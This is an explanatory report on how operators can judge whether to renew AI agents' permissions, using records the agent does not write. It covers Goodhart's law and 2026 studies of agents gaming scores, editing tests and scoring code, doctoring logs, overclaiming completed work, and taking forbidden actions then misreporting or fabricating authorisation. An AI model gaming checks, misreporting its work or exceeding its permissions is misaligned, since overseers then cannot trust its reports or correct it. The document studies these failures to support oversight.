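# Evidence for renewing AI agent permissions that the agent itself does not produce

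## What a permission renewal decides, and who writes the evidence for it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, merging code or moving money. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it, authorises such actions in advance, often for a limited period. A permission renewal is the decision, when that period ends, about whether the authorisation continues and with what scope. Companies have long made similar decisions about staff accounts, and they have carried much of that routine over to agents. Agents pose an added difficulty because much of what a reviewer can read about their conduct comes from the agents themselves or from the software that runs them.

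### Agents, harnesses and permissions

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program that sends it prompts, runs the tool calls in its output and feeds back the results until the task ends. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. The harness usually keeps the log too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging and tracing every step among its standard functions. The ordinary log of an agent's run is therefore written by part of the agent itself.

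A permission, or grant, is a recorded authorisation for an agent to take a class of actions within a set scope and period. For example, a retailer might use an agent to answer customers by email. The grant lets the agent reply to people who have written in and issue refunds of up to $200 each, for 90 days. Under a separate refund policy document, a refund is due when goods never arrived or the customer has sent them back. The agent reads a message, looks up the order and sends a reply through the company's mail gateway. If it judges that a refund is due, it calls a refund tool, which instructs the payment processor. The grant limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. If the agent sends 9,000 emails and issues 1,800 refunds in the 90 days, the refunds could total up to 1,800 × $200 = $360,000.

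When the retailer first granted this permission, it had an estimate of what the agent would need and perhaps some test results, but no record of the agent's conduct. On day 90 it has a history of 1,800 refunds, each of which was either due under the policy or not. If the retailer ignores this history when it renews the permission, it is relying on the same evidence as the first grant, which is now 90 days older.

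Renewal also differs from emergency revocation, in which the operator cuts off access after an incident and investigates afterwards. Renewals happen on a schedule, whether or not there has been an incident. The reviewer may well be looking at 90 days with no reported problems, which can mean either that the agent behaved well or that nobody noticed its misbehavior.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, already supports renewing agents' permissions. An operator can assign an agent a package of access rights with an expiry date. Each agent has a sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and its access reviews, separate from the technical staff who run it. As Microsoft describes the process, Entra notifies the sponsor when the expiry date approaches. The sponsor can request an extension, if policy permits one, and the request can start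 a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, which is a sensible default because a forgotten agent then doesn't keep its permissions. Approvers must "again confirm whether continued access is appropriate", but the process doesn't specify what they should look at to decide.

### How operators review permissions now

The usual answer comes from access recertification, in which a manager periodically reviews a list of accounts and confirms or removes their rights. Companies designed this routine for people. *Continuous Authorization for Autonomous Agent Ecosystem* (Gupta, 2026) notes that enterprise security assumes human actors with defined roles and separate sessions, while agents act continuously, work across systems and hand tasks to other agents.

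*Agent identity and permission management*, an overview from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns against reviewing agents on the same timetable as human staff, annually or after an incident. Agents' permissions can drift much faster as developers add tools and prompts. For example, when an agent runs into an access-denied error, a developer may widen its permissions to clear the error without anyone asking whether the agent should have been attempting the action.

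AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* describes the procedure. Software continually scans every agent's role for excessive rights, and the security team works through the findings each week. People also hold a formal review, more often for agents that can change production data than for agents that only look things up. Both rely on CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls to AWS's own interfaces. IAM Access Analyzer compares an agent's rights with its CloudTrail activity and lists the rights it has not used. In the version described in AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the tool looks back over a fixed 90 days, the full length of the refund agent's grant. The reviewers remove what the agent does not need, keep what they know it will need soon, and record their sign-off.

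This is useful evidence, and the agent did not write it. If somebody carelessly gave the refund agent the right to create and delete storage areas, and it never did either, the reviewer can remove that right with almost no disruption to the agent's work.

However, the comparison shows only what the agent used, not whether it used it properly. When a dormant permission becomes active, the analyzer automatically closes its finding, even if the use was improper. According to AWS, the related "last accessed" data include denied attempts, and their action-level detail covers only management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource. AWS classes calling a function that pays out a refund as a data event instead. The reviewer could therefore learn from these data that the agent had tried to reach the service on Tuesday, but not the refund's amount, customer or reason.

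AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Software issues each new credential under the same standing grant, so replacing a credential does not renew the permission itself. At one an hour, the refund agent could go through 2,160 credentials in 90 days without a person looking at any of its refunds.

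The other control checks authorisation at each action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that tests every request against written rules, kept outside the agent's code, before letting it through. AWS gives the example of a refund agent with a rule that allows refunds below $500. A similar rule set at $200 would block every attempt at a $250 refund, which a quarterly meeting cannot do. But it would allow two $175 refunds on the same order unless somebody had written another rule about orders, and it would allow a $150 refund for goods the customer had kept. Chetan Arora of Monash University, interviewed by The Indian Express about recent agent incidents, lists an agent's use of an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended among the things that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss.

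### Sorting the evidence by its writer

To judge whether an agent used its permissions properly, a reviewer needs an account of its individual actions. Financial auditors rank such accounts by source. The audit-evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, is *AS 1105*. It rates evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence that comes only from inside it. Under the standard, asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, judging whether a record deserves trust by who wrote it and who could change it. The evidence for the refund agent sorts as follows.

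| Evidence | Who writes it | What the retailer might have on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statements | The model | A summary: "1,800 refunds issued, all within policy" |
| The harness's log | The software that runs the model | One line per tool call, with order number and amount |
| Performance scores | A dashboard or evaluator, often working from the agent's output | Share of tickets closed, customer ratings |
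| Records of the systems the agent acts on | The mail gateway, the payment processor | A list of delivered emails and a ledger of payouts |
| Findings of outside reviewers | People or monitoring software outside the agent's control | Verdicts on a set of refunds, checked against the orders |

The first two rows are self-produced evidence, meaning that the agent or its harness writes it or can change it. A log is usually more detailed than a summary and looks more objective, but that does not make it independent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, investigators found that about a fifth of those agents had tried to doctor the logs of what they had done. This second-hand figure comes from an extreme episode and can't be used as the rate for a customer-service agent, but it does mean we can't assume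 an agent would never tamper with its log.

Scores are harder to classify as the agent's own evidence or someone else's. An agent that decides when a ticket counts as closed largely controls its score, even if another department computes it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure also tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

The fourth row holds the independent records, which the agent and its harness cannot alter. The system that keeps such a record is a second writer. Independence depends on access rights, not on which department owns the database. If the refund agent can mark an order as "goods returned", that entry is the agent's own statement, even though it sits in the retailer's order system and looks official. An independent record also may not show who acted. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a mail gateway lists an email from an account that a person might also have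 used, so the entry proves that somebody sent the email but not whether it was the agent.

Outside reviewers come last in the table because their findings depend on the rows above. A reviewer adds new evidence by checking refunds against the processor's ledger and the warehouse's returns, but even a careful grading of the harness's transcripts is subject to any errors in them. Reading more transcripts does not help much. Under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

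### Two ways a record can be wrong

Auditors test a record for occurrence, which means that the events in it happened, and separately for completeness, which means that no events are missing. In the retailer's case, the agent's log might include a refund that the payment processor rejected. It might also omit a refund that the processor paid, because the agent reached the refund tool by a route that the harness does not record.

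Comparing totals will not reliably reveal false or missing log entries. If 12 of the 1,800 refunds in the log never took place and the log also lacks 12 that did, both the log and the processor's ledger show 1,800. The reviewer has to check every log entry against the ledger to find the false ones, and every ledger entry against the log to find the missing ones.

The usual protections against tampering do not ensure that a log is accurate or complete. Many operators link log entries in a hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But the chain stays intact if an entry was false when it was written or if an event was never logged. Zhao cites a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness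 caught all 28. The test does not measure how often real logs are wrong, but it does show a clear difference between the two designs.

Evidence can have gaps even when no one has misbehaved. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail does not record data events by default, and AWS charges extra for them. These events include calls to functions and activity at the AgentCore gateway, which checks each of the agent's requests. An operator who never switched this logging on would reach day 90 with no CloudTrail record of what passed through the gateway. Legal duties to keep logs may not close such gaps, since a rule can require logging without specifying the records needed to settle a particular claim.

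For a renewal, a missing log entry is worse than a false one. The case for renewing rests mostly on the claim that the agent issued no improper refunds in 90 days. A reviewer can check a false entry and find that the event never happened, but a missing entry leaves them nothing to check. If the agent's log omits 20 improper refunds, someone who reads only that log sees 1,780 refunds, all of them proper.

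## Why a measure that the agent controls stops working once renewal depends on it

A reviewer with dozens of permissions to renew will want a number for each agent, such as the share of tasks it reports as successful or the count of violations in its log. Such a number can be informative, but it becomes less so once the operator renews permissions only for agents with 90% success or no logged violations.

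### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Campbell's law, a related claim that may be older, says that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

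*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail like this. It calls the goal G and the measure M. The decision-maker can't observe G, so they accept anything whose M meets a set threshold. When the refund agent is up for renewal, G might be the share of its payouts that were due under the policy, and M the share it reports as due.

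In the regressional form, M is G plus random error, so selecting for high M also selects for high error. Suppose that agents' true success rates average 83%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the operator scores each agent on 50 tasks, which adds a chance error of about 5 points. Skill and luck then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of an agent's lead over the mean reflects skill. An agent that scores 95% has an expected true rate of 83 + 0.5 × 12 = 89%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because a Bayesian correction like this one deals with it. Scoring each agent on more tasks also helps, and with 1,800 tasks the chance error falls below one point.

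The correction works only if very large errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure M and the goal G correlate negatively among the top scorers, so the agents with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them.

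The extremal form of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it can tolerate. Counts of logged violations could easily behave this way. Among agents with 5 to 30 logged violations a quarter, fewer may well mean better conduct. But an agent with none might have committed no violations, or somebody might have switched off its logging.

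In the causal form, somebody's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. A retailer might notice that tickets its agent closes quickly get good ratings, because easy cases are both quick and pleasant. If the retailer then tells the agent to close every ticket within an hour, speed will no longer predict satisfaction. People can also change the measure directly. If a developer makes the harness log only serious violations, the count of violations falls while the agent's conduct stays the same.

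The adversarial form requires a second party that has different goals, knows what the decision-maker will measure, and acts on that knowledge. For example, a refund agent might send its doubtful payouts through a route that the harness does not record, so that its violation count stays at zero. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, but warned that later models might be capable of them. Some later models have been. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) collects cases in which coding agents edited the tests they had to pass, and one in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission.

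### Error, training and selection

For a renewal it also matters where the pressure on the measure came from, because the remedies differ.

The first reason an agent's report may be wrong is honest error. For example, the payment processor rejects a refund, but the rejection never reaches the model, so the agent reports the refund as paid. This would happen even if nobody used the reports for anything. If all agents make such errors equally often, their reported success rates are too high but their ranking is still roughly right, and better software fixes the problem.

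Training or tuning can also push the measure up. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests, which rewards any way of passing them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave current models hard programming tasks in an environment sealed so that the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it. Gui attributes this behaviour to training environments where the answer did leak. Operators can produce a milder version of the problem without training anything. If a retailer rewrites its agent's prompt every month and keeps the version with the highest reported success, it is selecting for reported success, which can rise even when actual success does not.

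Even pressure within a single job can lead an agent to exploit a measure it controls. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked coding agents to improve their score on a public test whose answers were in the agents' workspace, and kept a second test hidden. In ten pilot runs with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the public score reached 100% every time, while average accuracy on the hidden test stayed near 81%. In the full study, with 13 agents and 34 tasks, a language model acting as judge found that 403 of 1,326 runs had exploited the public answers. The more capable agents did so more often. When users applied stronger pressure, the first exploit came earlier, at about round 4 on average instead of round 20.

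Chen and colleagues also found that an explicit instruction not to exploit the answers cut the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3% in their test of different prompts. The instruction is well worth adding, but a user who sees only the public score still can't tell which runs exploited the answers.

Selection by the reviewer is the easiest route to overlook because no agent has to change its behavior or intend anything. The numbers here are an illustration. An operator has 100 agents and will renew 20 of them. Eighty agents succeed on 85% of their tasks and report 85%. The other 20 succeed on 75% and report 95%, perhaps because their harness counts any run that ends without an error message as a success. The true average for the pool is

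(80 × 85% + 20 × 75%) / 100 = 83%.

If the reviewer renews the 20 agents with the best reports, all of them are inflators, and their true success rate is 75%. Choosing 20 agents at random would have given 83% on average. More generous cutoffs do less harm but are still worse than choosing at random. The best 50 reports come from the 20 inflators and 30 honest agents, who together average 81%, and the agents with the best 80 reports average 82.5%.

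Overstatement reverses the ranking only when it exceeds the true gap between the agents, which is 10 points here. If the 20 weaker agents had overstated their success by 9 points instead of 20, they would have reported 84%, ranked below the honest agents and lost their permissions, as they should. The closer the agents are in quality, the less overstatement is needed to reverse their ranking.

The damage grows if the operator fills the 80 vacant places with copies of the agents it renewed. Inflators then go from 20% of the pool to all of it in one round, and average reported success rises from 87% to 95% while average true success falls from 83% to 75%.

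*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes selection on a much larger scale, through a ranking that helps callers choose agents across the internet. An agent's rank depends on how often others use it and how well they report that it performed. This is better than asking the agent itself, but the paper still lists inflated successes and suppressed failures among the main threats. Cryptographic signatures would show who sent a report, but not whether it was true. The ranked agent can confirm how many calls it received, but that count doesn't show how many went well. The scheme therefore adds random audits of 1–5% of caller–agent relationships, with penalties for false reports. The paper supports the design with simulations and mathematical proofs, so its performance with real agents is unknown.

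### What a clean self-report is worth

Often the reviewer is considering only one agent and needs to know how much its clean report should reassure them. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of clean reports among agents that followed policy divided by the rate among agents that breached it. If the ratio is 1, a clean report provides no evidence about whether the agent followed policy.

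As another illustration, suppose that 5% of agents breach policy during a grant. When asked, 98% of conforming agents and 90% of breaching agents report no breach. An independent check also clears 98% of the conforming agents, but it clears only 20% of the breaching ones. For 1,000 agents, this gives:

| Evidence | Conforming agents cleared (of 950) | Breaching agents cleared (of 50) | Chance that a cleared agent breached |
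|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 931 | 45 | 45 / 976 = 4.6% |
| The independent check | 931 | 10 | 10 / 941 = 1.1% |

The self-report has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09, so it raises the odds that the agent conformed only from 19 to 1 to about 21 to 1. The independent check has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9 and raises the odds to about 93 to 1. Both methods pass 98% of conforming agents, so the difference comes entirely from the share of breaching agents they pass, which is 90% for the self-report and 20% for the independent check.

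Under Goodhart's law, a clean self-report becomes weaker evidence of conformance once renewal depends on it. Suppose that before anyone used the self-report for renewals, only half of the breaching agents reported no breach. A clean report then lowered the chance of a breach from 5% to 2.6%. After the operator ties renewal to the report, tuning and selection favor agents that give clean reports, and the share of breaching agents that report no breach rises to 90%. If it reaches 98%, the same share as among conforming agents, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean report leaves the chance of a breach at 5%, even if the report's wording has not changed.

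Asking the agent for reports more often does not solve the problem, because the reports are not independent of one another. If an agent, or a fault in its harness, conceals a breach on Monday, the same cause will probably conceal it on Tuesday, so 90 clean daily reports may be little better as evidence than one. A reviewer who multiplied the 1.09 by itself 90 times would put the chance of a breach at about 1 in 40,000, but only by wrongly treating the reports as independent.

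Self-reports are more useful when unfavorable. In the same example, 19 conforming and 5 breaching agents report a breach, so a report of a breach raises the chance that the agent actually committed one from 5% to 21%. A reviewer should follow up on these admissions.

### When the agent can edit its own score

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can change the code that scores it. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks, which were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each run, the agent had a fresh folder containing the training code, the data and the scoring script, and could propose changes to any of them. The study recorded the agent's edits and file accesses and compared the reported score with a reference score.

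The runs were repeated under four sets of rules. Under the first, the agent could edit the scoring script and its training code could read the test data. Under the second, a clean copy of the scoring code outside the folder computed the score. The third blocked the training code from reading the test data but left the scoring script open to edits. The fourth combined both protections.

The worst case was a scripted attacker, which falsified the score and reached the test data in every unprotected run. Each protection alone stopped one attack but never the other, while combining them stopped both.

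Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents that were told to improve the score, with no suggestion that they should cheat. These agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of the runs ended with a compromised score when the agents could edit the scoring script, but none did when the clean copy computed the score. This follows more or less from the design, since editing the script no longer affected the score. Locking the scoring code lengthened the median run by 25–31%, although full protection lengthened control runs, in which the agent made no edits, by only about 2%.

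The 50% figure can't be used as an estimate for a modern customer-service agent. The study used TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, both small and old by 2026 standards. The figure also pools two agent designs, so one may have edited the scoring code every time and the other never. Any change to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whether or not the agent was trying to cheat.

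The finding that each protection stops only one attack matters more for renewals. Suppose the retailer stops using the harness's success rate and has its finance department calculate the share of refunds that were due. If the agent can still mark orders as returned, the retailer has protected the calculation but not the data it uses, which is like locking the scoring script and leaving the test data open.

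### Independent measures become targets too

An independent measure can also become a target, so moving the whole measure out of the agent's reach does not end the problem. The research organisation METR encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

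The model in this test found ways to raise its score, even though it did not write the score itself. METR (2026) reported that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and that in another task it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

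The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Under its standard rule, which counts them as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. All three also depend on METR catching the cheating, since any exploit it missed would count as a success under every rule.

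METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A drop from 12 logged violations to none is therefore hard to interpret on its own, even when the agent did not write the log.

An agent that can't write the measure itself may still have an incentive to satisfy it in the easiest way. *Who Grades the Agent?* points out that an outside evaluator still has to read the agent's files, run its code or check its effects, and that the agent's work can influence the score through each of these. Suppose a retailer judges its refund agent by customer complaints, which go to a separate department that the agent can't reach. The easiest way for the agent to avoid complaints is to refund everyone who asks,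 because customers who kept the goods won't complain about getting their money back.

Keeping the measure outside the agent's control is still worthwhile, because gaming it then takes more than editing a number. An agent that can't edit the complaint count has to pay out improper refunds to lower it, and those refunds appear in the payment processor's ledger with no matching return at the warehouse. The retailer can also choose a measure closer to its goal, such as the share of refunds with a matching return or failed delivery, although the agent might find an easy way to game that too.

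It also helps if the agent can't predict what the reviewer will check. The hidden test in Chen and colleagues' pilot study stayed informative because the agents never saw its data or their results on it. If the retailer checks a few refunds each week and then tunes the agent until those refunds pass, the check will no longer provide independent evidence.

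## How often agents' reports differ from what they did

The rates of clean self-reports in the last section were illustrative. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents' reports are wrong by comparing them with another record of the work. Most of their evidence comes from coding agents. The groups count different things as wrong, so averaging their rates would make little sense.

A report can mislead in several ways. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know, such as 20 refunds that the agent paid without checking for a return. An overclaim credits the agent with work it did not do, such as checking all 1,800 orders when it checked 1,500. A wrong attribution gives the wrong place, time or person for something that did happen, as when the refund agent cites a supervisor's approval that came only after the payout. A reviewer can find all of these by comparing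 the report with a good record of the work. Deliberate falsification, in which the agent has the correct facts and misstates them, is harder to establish because the reviewer also needs evidence of what the agent knew.

### What reports leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A session could leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its closing report to the developer. The researchers sorted the steps in each record into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, to compare the plans and reports with the tool calls.

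Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops without running the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. The table applies the study's three measures to this example, where P is the plan, L is the log and R is the report. LCS is the largest number of steps that two records share in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

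| Measure | Formula | In the example | Mean across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the work from the plan | 1 − LCS(P, L) / length of P | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Omission from the report | Share of L that no claim in R refers to | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Repair, or drift of the report back to the plan | (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / length of R | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | 0.11 |

The average report therefore referred to only about 9% of the agent's actions. The figure is low partly because each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve test files" would count as covering just one. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions would be counted as omitting at least 55 of them (93%), however honest it was.

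In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions, so a short report was not much of a warning sign either. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked which types of action it implied, the answers matched the log with an average F1 score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The retailer shouldn't hold a brief summary against its refund agent, but it can't use that summary to reconstruct 1,800 refunds.

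In 39% of sessions, the report resembled the plan more than it resembled the log. This became more common as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of that correlation results from the formulas themselves. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair can't exceed zero. The correlation is consistent with agents playing down their changes of plan, but the formulas' contribution makes it weaker evidence for this, and the researchers don't claim that it shows intent.

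### Claims of work that never happened

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that some reports also made false claims, which omission rates don't measure. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push command.

The researchers also tried to measure how common unsupported claims were by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. The process marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported. But a person who checked 99 of the model's verdicts rejected 63 of the claims, 37 of which the model had accepted. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, although these errors suggest that the true figure may be higher.

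In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a claim that is easy to check. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. When a review was incomplete, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

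The researchers tested 12 models on five tasks, 20 times each, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. This left 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not disclose this | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

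Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80%) came with a misleading report. The test was lenient, since an agent that read only one line of each file and claimed to have read everything would be counted in the first row.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

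Models also misled users in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of 100 runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 runs and never misled by omission. A reviewer who counted only false statements would prefer Grok, even though it misled the user in 62 runs and Opus in 36.

These tasks involved long reading, which makes skipping files more likely, so the rates may not apply to short jobs such as answering one email. The closest equivalent for the retailer would be asking its agent to review the quarter's 1,800 refunds and say whether each was due.

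### Real work in the wrong place

Some false claims are based on real work. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) looked for ten announced fixes in the code of AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents. They used fixed rules to search each named file for the promised change, such as a check on incoming data, and found six of the ten.

In two of the other four cases, the code was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder the search didn't cover. In the fourth, the setting does appear in a file with the claimed name, and Lei and Lei can't reproduce their own negative verdict. Some version of the promised code existed in all four cases, and none of the ten claims is a clear invention. However, finding the code doesn't prove that the announced fix added it.

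When the code isn't in the file the agent named, the agent may have edited the wrong file or reported the wrong name. The difference would matter a great deal for refunds. If the agent reports a refund on order 4471 and the payment processor paid out on order 4417, the agent either mistyped the order number in its report or paid the wrong customer.

Lei and Lei also checked whether each file had changed at or after the announcement, and three claims failed. This is a poor test, because an honest agent would normally make a fix before announcing it.

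Ten claims can show that such errors happen but not how common they are. The ten were all the code-level claims the researchers found on one platform, and the people who checked them also run agents there. Even in a random sample of ten, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. According to the paper's disclosure, the human author operates the account that announced the fixes, so it isn't clear how far the announcements were an agent's own reports.

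### When the agent already has the facts

An agent might misreport because it has lost track of what it did. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested this explanation in *The Agent Knew*. They built pairs of simulated office tasks with mock tools. The two tasks in each pair differed in one fact, which made a key action allowed in one and forbidden in the other. The test environment kept its own log of what the agent did, and a language model compared each report with that log.

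In one episode, the agent had to reduce a company's cloud bill. It read that another team had reserved a cluster of machines and that stopping the cluster was not allowed, but stopped it anyway. It then asked the owner for permission to stop the cluster, as though it were still running, and the owner refused. In its final report, the agent told the user that the bill could not come down because the owner had refused.

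In another episode, the owner approved a similar late request, and the report presented the approval as if it had come before the action. A reviewer could catch this wrong attribution by comparing the times of the approval and the action.

The four models were open-weight systems with 20 to 30 billion parameters. After reading the decisive fact, they took the forbidden action in 2–13% of episodes. Their reports on those violations were false in 5% of cases for Gemma 4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse Glimmer. Multiplying the two rates for each model shows that a violation followed by a false report occurred in roughly 0.4–2% of episodes. Gemma 4 broke the rules most often but misreported its violations least often, so a reviewer can't infer good conduct from honest reports.

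The researchers then took episodes in which the agent had asked for permission after acting, and restarted them just before it wrote its report. They added a message with the true activity log, which listed each action that had changed something and its result, and asked for the report. A control run was identical except that it used a neutral request. The share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%.

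Missing information therefore explains few of these false reports. If the retailer doubts its agent's summary, sending the agent the payment ledger and asking again may well produce the same answer. A general reminder to re-check the report against the actions even increased false reports.

Fayyazi and colleagues had more success with a stricter form, but only for some models. The form required the agent to list what it had done, the tool results that supported each statement, and anything that had failed or was not permitted. In episodes with a late permission request, false reports fell from 76% to 30% for Muse Glimmer and from 84% to 63% for Gemma 4. For gpt-oss, false reports rose slightly in those episodes and from 13% to 40% after other violations.

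Requiring an agent to fill in a form can lead it to make a false statement where its ordinary report only left something out. In one gpt-oss episode, the agent had used a colleague's personal access token, and its ordinary report didn't mention whose token it was. When it had to fill in a field for limitations, it falsely wrote that no step had involved a policy violation.

It is harder to tell whether the agents misreported deliberately. Fayyazi and colleagues describe the false reports as knowing, because the facts were in the agent's context. In the cluster episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had acted without permission. This is stronger evidence of deliberate falsification than a mismatch between a report and a log, but it isn't conclusive. After the owner refused, the model's reasoning continued as if the cluster were still running, which could be confusion. Intent is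 clearer when an agent alters the log itself, as some reportedly tried to do in the Hugging Face incident.

The same paper also examined 894 actions by four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, in a simulated customer-service test, which is closer to the retailer's situation. Of the 227 actions that broke policy, 26% came after the agent told the customer something false that made the action look permitted. In one case, Claude told a customer that a three-day-old booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund.

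Fayyazi and colleagues describe this as fabricating the authorisation, and they found no such statements before the 667 permitted actions. However, an honest mistake about the date would also produce both the false statement and the improper refund, and an agent making a permitted refund would have no need for a false excuse. Either way, a reviewer who read only the conversation would see a reason that seems to satisfy the policy, and would have to look up the booking to learn it was false.

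### Misreports in ordinary use

Tests like these can make misreporting look more common or more harmful than it is in everyday work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept the 16,118 episodes that the conversation supported. About 5,800 of the sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, so the two studies overlap.

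Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. That is 18 episodes for every 100 sessions, although one session can contain several. In a typical example, a developer asked for a full check of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

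The 22.58% is a share of the problems developers raised, so it does not mean 22.58% of reports were wrong. Tang and colleagues did not count accurate reports, and they could not count false ones that developers missed or worked around without comment.

Most of the problems did little damage. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort or reducing their trust. They judged that 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and that 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The small number of serious cases is reassuring, although the study gives no separate figures for misreports and its severity labels agreed with those of human experts only 64% of the time.

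That low figure may depend on developers watching the work. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. It corrected itself without prompting in 3%. Nobody is there to object when a refund agent works overnight, and the retailer can't undo a payout as easily as a developer can undo an edit.

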